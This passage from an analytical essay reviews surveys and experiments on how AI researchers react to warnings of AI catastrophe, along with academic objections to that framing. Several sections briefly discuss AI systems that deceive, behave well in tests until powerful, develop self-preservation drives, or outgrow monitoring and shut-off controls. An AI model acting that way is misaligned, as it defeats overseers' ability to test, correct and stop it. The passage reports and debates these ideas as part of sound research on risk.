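| Share saying that people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings, almost entirely or to a large extent | 59% | 55% |

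Concern fell from 48% to 38% on the general question, which is too large a fall to be chance, but it is hard to interpret because answers to the more specific questions barely changed. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, so a real change of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed. AI Impacts had also expanded its survey from two venues to six, although respondents from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample.

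Support for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, before the surge in warnings. Dramatic popular accounts were already in circulation during those years, as *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. Support might have grown faster without them.

Even a perfectly measured trend could not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better AI systems. Suppose GPT-4 had raised researchers' average estimate of extinction risk by five percentage points, and irritation at the pause letter had lowered it by five. The surveys would have shown no change, just as they would if neither event had mattered. Researchers were reacting to something, because their forecast for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two rounds. Yet they did not, on the whole, expect AI to be more dangerous. The warnings may have backfired and cancelled out the effect of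 the technology, or researchers may simply not have thought that faster progress made disaster more likely.

Most of these questions also measure belief in the risk rather than respect for the people who publicise it. The question about misunderstandings comes closest to measuring credibility. In both years, more than half of respondents attributed people's worries about future AI risks largely to misunderstandings of AI research, although a similar share put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more. Many researchers apparently accept that there is some danger but think the people worried about it are confused. However, respondents had to decide for themselves which people and worries the question referred to, and may have been thinking of armed robots, mass unemployment or the pause letter.

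The share of researchers who blamed public worry on misunderstandings fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance. It should have risen if the warnings of 2023 had made researchers more contemptuous of that worry, so this is some evidence against a large backlash against hype that year. However, better AI systems may have made the public's worries look more reasonable at the same time.

More recent results suggest unease has grown. In the 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future than current or faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Because the figures come from different surveys, the difference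 between them does not measure a trend.

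## Experiments that gave AI researchers different arguments to read

Surveys record what AI researchers already believe about catastrophic risk, but not how they would react to a better or worse account of it. Testing that requires giving them something to read. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, did this with 28 people in 2022. Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also randomized which readings people received. These are the most direct tests available, but both are small, and neither compared a vivid and a sober version of the same argument.

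### Eight introductions to AI safety

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns asked randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences to read or watch eight short introductions to AI safety. Participants scored each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the resulting ranks, with a range where Gates and Burns grouped several introductions together.

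| Author and reading | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning professor: blog posts on how AI systems change as they grow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates: talk on what AI researchers think about risk | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, language researcher: essay asking colleagues to engage with AI safety | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI: essay on common arguments about alignment | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
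| Stuart Russell, computer scientist: short essay on the alignment problem | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher: talk on research directions | 6–7 | Not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy: essay on why alignment could be hard | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy: talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

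Gates and Burns concluded that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by and for people like themselves. They noted with some regret that effective altruists like the three least popular pieces, and that they themselves thought all three were great. Participants' written comments were consistent with the scores. Several wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and the emphasis on fear or existential risk, and asked for empirical evidence instead of speculation.

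Cotra and Carlsmith both argue at length and with many qualifications, in a style unlike that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If researchers disliked even these pieces, they probably objected to the subject or the method of argument, and a calmer tone would not have helped much. This result therefore gives little support to the claim that dramatic framing puts academics off.

Participants could also see who had written each piece, so they may have rated the author rather than the argument. Gates's talk is some evidence against this, because it ranked second even though Gates was not an AI researcher, but it reported AI researchers' opinions. Everyone read the pieces in the same order, starting with Russell and Bowman, followed by Steinhardt, Carlsmith, Cotra, Christiano, Gates and Schulman. Tiredness is unlikely to explain Carlsmith's low marks, since Carlsmith came early, but reading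 Steinhardt just before may have made Carlsmith seem more speculative.

Some of the ranks could also be due to chance. Steinhardt's piece had an average liking score of 5.7 and Gates's had 5.4, each with a standard error of about 0.2. One reader of the results calculated that a gap at least this large would appear 29% of the time if the two pieces were equally popular. That calculation treated the scores as coming from separate groups, but the same people rated both pieces, so a test that accounted for this might be more sensitive. The gap between the top and bottom of the list is more likely to be real.

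### Engineering and philosophy

Steinhardt's posts help explain what the participants disliked. The introductory post, *More is Different for AI*, distinguishes two ways of thinking about the dangers of future AI systems. The Engineering approach starts from existing systems and looks for problems that are already serious or likely to get worse. The Philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and uses thought experiments, such as Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, even if nothing like them could happen today.

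The Engineering and Philosophy approaches sometimes lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. Engineers and philosophers both think AI systems with the wrong objectives are a growing problem, engineers because of cases like Facebook's recommendation system and philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in *Superintelligence*. They disagree more about what to do next. An engineer who sees a self-driving car fail in unusual conditions considers it an important safety problem, whereas a philosopher may expect more training data to fix it and worry instead about tasks for which people could never supply the right data. According to Steinhardt, committed engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, and committed philosophers think most Engineering work is irrelevant.

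Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, but came to think that most machine-learning researchers significantly underrate Philosophy. He put the typical researcher's sympathy for it at about 0%. He mainly argues that AI systems have repeatedly gained qualitatively new behaviour as they grew, so the empirical record gives reason to expect more surprises, and that thought experiments are one of the few ways to anticipate them. He also thinks philosophers underrate experiments on current systems.

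Gates and Burns assigned the introduction and the next three posts, which make the case for thought experiments. They left out the post after those, which explains Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with Philosophy. So the participants gave their highest marks to a defence of the approach they complained about elsewhere. Perhaps they accepted it because a fellow researcher had argued for it from the history of their field.

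Researchers may also have accepted Steinhardt's posts because they could agree with them and carry on exactly as before. His introduction mentions a threat to humanity only as something the Philosophy side believes. A reader of the study pointed out that the better-liked pieces generally emphasized existential risk less, and that Gates and Burns had not asked how much each piece changed anyone's view of that risk. The reader also worried that gentle introductions might attract people to safety problems that have little to do with human survival. In that case, alignment would gain credibility, much as nanotechnology did, while researchers lost sight of the original concern.

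Another reader objected that testing which presentation works best assumes the arguments are sound and only their wording needs fixing. The reader said that knowledgeable researchers may have good reasons for setting different priorities. Gates replied that a separate set of interviews had looked into those reasons.

### Conversations with researchers

Gates conducted those interviews in February and March 2022. Gates talked to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, and had chosen 92 of them at random from submissions to two of the same conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's archive. Gates presented two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided over both. Common objections to the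 arguments themselves were that developers would solve the problem in the ordinary course of their work, or that testing would catch it.

Gates then looked for factors that predicted sympathy with the arguments, and reported the results in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Researchers who thought AI would never match people in every area were almost never concerned. Those at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic (rank correlation 0.37), which does not fit the idea that alignment appeals mainly to people on the margins of the field. But Gates tested dozens of possible relationships without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of the relationships found will have appeared by chance.

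Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Researchers who considered working on alignment mostly wanted to know which problems were close to their existing skills. Gates concluded that anyone who wants researchers to take up alignment should bring them concrete projects rather than general philosophical ideas.

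These are large effects for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also be a lower opinion of alignment. And spending an hour with a courteous interviewer is a very different experience from seeing a headline about extinction.

Arkose, a non-profit that tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in AI safety, had a similar experience on a larger scale. Its staff held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, lasting 37 minutes on average. The staff openly introduced existential and catastrophic risk, then discussed research that suited the person's expertise. About half of those called gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of those who did said the call had sped up their involvement in safety. Even if nobody else benefited, that is about 40% of everyone called, so naming the extreme risk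 does not always drive researchers away.

Only 2.3% of the people Arkose approached responded, and those who booked a call were presumably already curious. Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of money. Funders rarely gave reasons, but one guess at Arkose was that they feared clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety.

### Field's random assignment

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics. Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, gave each a short text chosen at random, and then had them rate the statements again. The statements came from objections that Gates's interviewees had raised. These were the answers before the reading, with 5 meaning strong agreement.

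| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Average, academics | Average, AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Some AI systems, now or later, may deserve moral concern | 57% | 3.29 | 4.29 |
| Existing methods can produce such AI | 27% | 2.40 | 3.57 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
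| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| People can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 2.14 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

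At least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both the fifth and the ninth statements. Agreeing with both is reasonable, and is roughly what one would expect from someone who takes the problem seriously but dislikes how its advocates talk about it.

One of the four texts was Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", a short summary of the alignment problem. Another was Joy's *Wired* essay, which is mainly about other technologies. The third was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The last was a *Wired* news article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk.

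Participants found Russell's essay the most plausible and convincing of the four. After reading, they leaned slightly further towards concern, but the shift could have been chance, and Field found no significant differences between the texts. Aschenbrenner's scenario, the most dramatic text, produced much the same answers as the ordinary news article, so it neither persuaded researchers of catastrophic risk nor visibly put them off the idea.

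Gates and Burns had used the same essay by Russell, and their participants ranked it in the middle. It did better in Field's survey, probably because the other readings were different. Russell looks measured beside a prophetic essay and a scenario about an AI race, but less technical than Steinhardt. How sober a warning seems may depend largely on what else the reader has seen.

Some participants explained what they disliked about their text. One complained about an extrapolation of AI progress that resembled Kurzweil's forecasts about computer chips and brains. Another wrote that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows that trends cannot be used to predict the future. A third, the only one of these to complain about drama, saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

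### How large an effect Field could have missed

Field's null result does not rule out a moderate effect, because only 87 people continued past the reading, which left about 22 in each group. With groups of that size, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/22), or about 0.30 standard deviations. A real difference would have to be about 2.8 times that standard error, or roughly 0.85 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

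The standard deviations of responses to the nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32 points, so 0.85 standard deviations is about one point on the five-point scale. Field could reliably detect an effect only if a few pages of text moved the average reader about that far, for example from "neutral" to "agree". That is more than half the 1.7-point gap between academics and AI safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

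Effects of that size are rare. The climate messages that researchers tested on thousands of people moved attitudes by a few percentage points at most. If Aschenbrenner's scenario had shifted opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, about a quarter of a point, Field would have had roughly a 10% chance of detecting it. Comparing how much each person's answer changed, rather than the final answers, would have made smaller effects easier to detect. If people's first and second answers were correlated at 0.8, the smallest reliably detectable difference would fall to a little over half a standard deviation, which is still large.

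Of the 111 participants, 24 dropped out before the final part. Some may have stopped because the text annoyed them. If more people abandoned the dramatic texts than the neutral one, the responses of those who remained would make the dramatic texts look less harmful than they were.

The experiment therefore rules out little beyond a very large effect in either direction, at least among people willing to finish the survey. Its results are compatible with either a modest backlash against hype or modest persuasion. It measured beliefs about AI, so a participant who came away thinking less of Aschenbrenner, or of alignment researchers in general, might have given the same nine answers as before.

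### Familiarity with the arguments

Field's survey is also the source of the finding that researchers who know the alignment literature worry more. Of the participants, 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, 21% for instrumental convergence and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition, which is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had *heard of* instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that more people than that had at least heard of it.)

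Participants who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people, or 23% of the sample, were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15% represents about four people.

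These results do not show that ignorance causes scepticism, because worried people may read more about alignment. The sample also included a few AI safety researchers, probably seven, since their averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh. They scored 1.7 points below everyone else on whether the risks are overstated, and they presumably knew the terminology very well. A rough calculation shows that this group alone could produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

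Knowing the jargon is also different from knowing the argument. Just over half of the participants agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, the core of instrumental convergence, although 63% barely knew that term. Gates likewise found only a weak link between having heard of AI safety and sympathy for the arguments. Random assignment is the right way to test whether learning an argument changes minds, but Field's experiment was too small to show whether it does.

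### Later studies of other audiences

Nobody seems to have published another randomised trial of this kind on AI researchers since. The closest study is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. At the event, Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and the audience.

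The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who said they had expert knowledge of the arguments, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These results come from too few people to show that the dramatic account persuades newcomers but puts off experts. None of the ten experts raised their estimate, compared with 22% of people who had heard "a great deal" about the subject. If the experts had been just as likely to raise theirs, there would still have been about a one in twelve chance that none of them would. They called themselves experts in the debate about AI risk and were not necessarily AI researchers. Only eight people in the whole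 sample were faculty or academic researchers. Everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

Two experiments on the general public are more useful as models. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about AI into two versions each, with the same substance. One version described AI systems in human terms, as thinking and deciding, and the other avoided such language. A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. 815 Americans passed a reading test and gave usable answers.

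Human-sounding verbs made little or no difference to most of what Hou and colleagues measured. The 97 people who read about catastrophe came to think worse of AI's effect on society and became less confident in safety testing. Surprisingly, the results were inconclusive on whether they changed their views about people losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to what a text claims than to its style. If that is also true of academics, softening a warning's style would do little for its reception unless the writer also softened the claim. But human-sounding verbs are a much milder feature of style than telling readers that everyone will certainly die, so the result may not extend to such extreme language.

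*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, also from AI Impacts, describes four polls in which about 570 participants in total estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, before and after reading one of eleven arguments, including a control. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most. The appeal to expert opinion did worst, which somewhat surprised AI Impacts. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement relied almost entirely on the names of experts. Academics may respond differently to expert opinion, since Gates and Burns's participants asked specifically to hear from AI researchers.

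### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would use two versions of one argument for catastrophic AI risk, one vivid and one sober, as Hou and colleagues did with their articles. Sceptical researchers would check beforehand that both versions made the same claims with the same confidence. Half the copies of each version would carry the name of a respected computer scientist, and the other half the name of a well-known campaigner. Both people would have to endorse both versions, so that nobody was deceived. A fifth group would read something about AI unrelated to risk.

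The organisers would need to recruit participants without mentioning danger, because the reactions that matter most are those of people like Dietterich, who declined the AI Impacts survey after seeing its questions. They would also need to record who stopped reading, since giving up on the vivid version after a paragraph would be a clear sign that it had lost credibility.

After the reading, participants would say how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Separately, they would say whether they would invite the author to give a seminar, let a student write a thesis on the subject, or support hiring someone who worked on it. A vivid text might make participants think a catastrophe was more likely but leave them less willing to host the author or support work on the subject.

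To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, each group would need about 390 people, or nearly 2,000 altogether. This is feasible, since Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 AI researchers by offering $50 each. At the same rate, paying participants would cost about $100,000.

Researchers' later behaviour matters more than their survey answers, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) shows how to measure it. In this randomised experiment, some preprint authors were emailed a link to AI-generated feedback on their manuscript, while others received nothing. The experimenters then collected both groups' publications over the following twelve months and checked them for AI-written text. An experiment on framing could track participants' papers in the same way and count new work on alignment or citations to alignment research.

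Such changes are rare, so this part would need more people. If 2% of researchers would take up a safety topic within a year anyway, and the sober text doubled that to 4%, the experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. The experimenters could also send several texts over a year instead of one, which would be closer to how academics encounter warnings about AI.

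## Academics' stated objections to the framing, and the replies

Participants in the reading experiments left only brief comments on what they disliked. Other academics have explained at length, in essays, editorials and reviews, why they object to warnings of AI catastrophe. Some dispute the claim that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others think the framing does harm whether or not the claim is true, or distrust the people making it. These published objections may understate how much tone matters, because a professor who finds a bestseller's tone irritating will probably criticize its argument in print, which colleagues respect more. They also leave out academics who lost interest without writing anything.

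### Whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not share the fears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. On Etzioni's behalf, AAAI had asked 193 of its fellows, who are senior AI researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said more than 25 years, and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

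Stuart Russell, one of the 67.5%, saw a serious threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that the survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They pointed out that the same answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had surveyed the most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. He had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dafoe and Russell added that nobody ignores climate change just because its worst effects are decades away.

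In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. So part of the quarrel was about a claim of imminent doom that Bostrom had never made. His book is long, qualified and explicit about timing, but it was still misread this way, because even an author who chooses sober wording can't control the version that reaches other academics.

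The argument from distance has become much weaker since then. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who is sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts, notes that in 2022 forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results make it hard to dismiss the subject as too remote to study, though they don't show that AI will escape human control.

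A newer version of the objection is that nobody knows how to get from today's systems to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, responded to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He wrote that superintelligence is many key innovations away, if it is possible at all, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a science-fiction trope that lets people avoid technical details.

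Williams cites some direct evidence on that last point, an assessment by the research organisation METR. It found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. The assessment measures something Newport treats as a story. Faster progress on benchmarks is still a long way from superintelligence, because it could slow again or fail to carry over to other work.

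### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed academic alternative to the catastrophic view. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely but deny that this will lead to a loss of human control.

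"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products. Inventions can come quickly, but the other two stages take decades, because organisations must change how they work and because mistakes can do serious harm. Factories took nearly forty years to benefit much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign them around production lines. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, although it had done well in the company's own tests. Part of the problem was that the tool used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which suggests the doctor already suspected an infection.

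Narayanan and Kapoor then distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence generally assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They also doubt that a badly misaligned system would be given much power. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some as quickly as possible would be sent back for repair long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

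People who fear superintelligence could reply that a smarter system might behave well in every test and misbehave only once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by using AI to detect it. Those who fear superintelligence would answer that a system far more capable than its examiners could defeat any such test. The two sides disagree about how AI systems and institutions work, and calmer writing would not settle that.

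Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most "speculative" of the risks they discuss, but they use the word in an unusual sense. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. The chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, since the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. On that definition, calling the risk speculative is a reason to fund research into it.

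Their opinion of existing research also depends on its stated purpose. They write that technical safety work looks like an unsolved problem when judged by the "fuzzy and unrealistic goal" of guaranteeing that a superintelligent system shares human values, but that it has produced a great many useful ideas when judged by whether it makes accidents less likely. This is some of the strongest written evidence that alignment researchers could gain respect by describing their work differently. But the researchers would be changing more than their tone, because fewer accidents is a much more modest promise than human survival.

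Critics have attacked the position's predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, describes these predictions as already false or soon to be. This is slightly premature for forecasting. In a comparison that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in summer 2026, a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. The professionals had been far ahead a year earlier, so the prediction may soon prove false.

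The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, answers a critic who thinks AI's economic effects have been normal so far but its risks are not. The critic worries that AI will quickly become dangerous in many new areas, as it has in hacking and biology, and wants governments to restrict what companies release. The essay favours resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand attacks and accidents whatever their source.

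Calm language has also caused misunderstandings. Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that they were not saying that nothing important was happening. Readers had apparently taken the word to imply a milder claim than Narayanan and Kapoor were making.

Their position has since moved somewhat closer to that of the people they criticise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace, and they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They describe alignment as only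 one part of a broad set of defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between their earlier essay and this one, so a prominent dramatic warning did not stop these sceptics from setting out to study one of its main premises, though they might have done so sooner without it.

Williams thinks that even the best sceptical arguments suggest only that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and social change more gradual than in the boldest forecasts. They do not show that AI is heading in a different direction. Williams also thinks that none of them is conclusive, so a reasonable sceptic has to allow for being wrong.

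### Whether doomsday talk distracts from present harms

The best-known objection to the framing is a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, about a month after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. The editors reported that many AI researchers and ethicists they had spoken to were frustrated by doomsday talk. In the passages that appear in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, they argue that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argue that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

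Many academics made similar complaints that spring. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan made a more careful version of the argument. They pointed out that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, a war involving a nuclear power and climate change were all under way. They added that if the executives who signed thought their next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once.

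Some of this unease predates ChatGPT. In 2022 interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts worried that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues. One interviewee from the arts and humanities said that books like Bostrom's contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. This is an objection to the vividness of the stories, so it would apply even to one that was entirely plausible.

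In *Big bang, low bar*, a detailed reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. He takes the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. In 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is 500,000 times that limit.

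On this view, the burden of proof is heavier for those who want to set the risk aside. They must be extremely confident that it is negligible, whereas a reasonable doubt is enough to justify investigating it. Price found it reckless of *Nature*'s editors to dismiss the concerns of people like Russell as "fearmongering narratives" without comparable expertise on the other side. Price co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has an interest in the matter, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

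Critics could reply that any claim becomes important if its author imagines a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. They are, but surveys also suggest that many are offhand guesses. His principle also supports studying a risk better than it shows what to do about it. Drastic precautions carry risks too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make ordinary harms worse by concentrating power.

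Brauner and Chan (2023) replied more simply, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that people can talk about doomsday and present harms together. Researchers can test whether people actually do.

### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

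In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential threats, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

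The headlines about existential threats made people more worried about them, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
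|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first experiment) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second experiment) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second experiment) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, the only result that suggested distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about present harms.

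Hoes and Gilardi's study is a weaker answer to *Nature*'s editors, who were worried mainly about investment, regulation and who gets a hearing. Participants could raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, but a funding agency with a fixed budget, a conference with a limited number of places or a professor with time for one new project has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did not study research funding or the attention of academics, so existential warnings could still take resources from work on bias without changing what the public worries about. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

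The headlines also provide little evidence about tone, because Hoes and Gilardi deliberately kept the style constant. Campaigners have also asked whether extinction is a good subject for persuading people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that talking about extinction has not mobilised the public for long. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. Following that advice would satisfy many academics who object to doomsday talk, but mostly because it would move the discussion away from extinction.

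### Whether the messengers have something to gain

Academics have questioned the motives of AI companies in two opposing ways. *Nature*'s editors thought frightening talk helps companies avoid regulation. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google's main AI research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring about regulation, because strict licensing would burden competitors who give their software away. These accounts can't both be the main explanation for the warnings, although a company could resist some rules and welcome others.

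Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. His case helps test objections to who is giving the warning, since he had no product to sell and few people have better credentials in the field. Yet his warnings prompted Mittelstadt and Wachter to write about science fiction dressed up as science, so a distinguished and independent source is evidently not enough for some academics.

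More academics than company executives signed the extinction statement. Brauner and Chan count more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories. This counts against the claim that the worry is only marketing, though professors can also have industry funding or shares.

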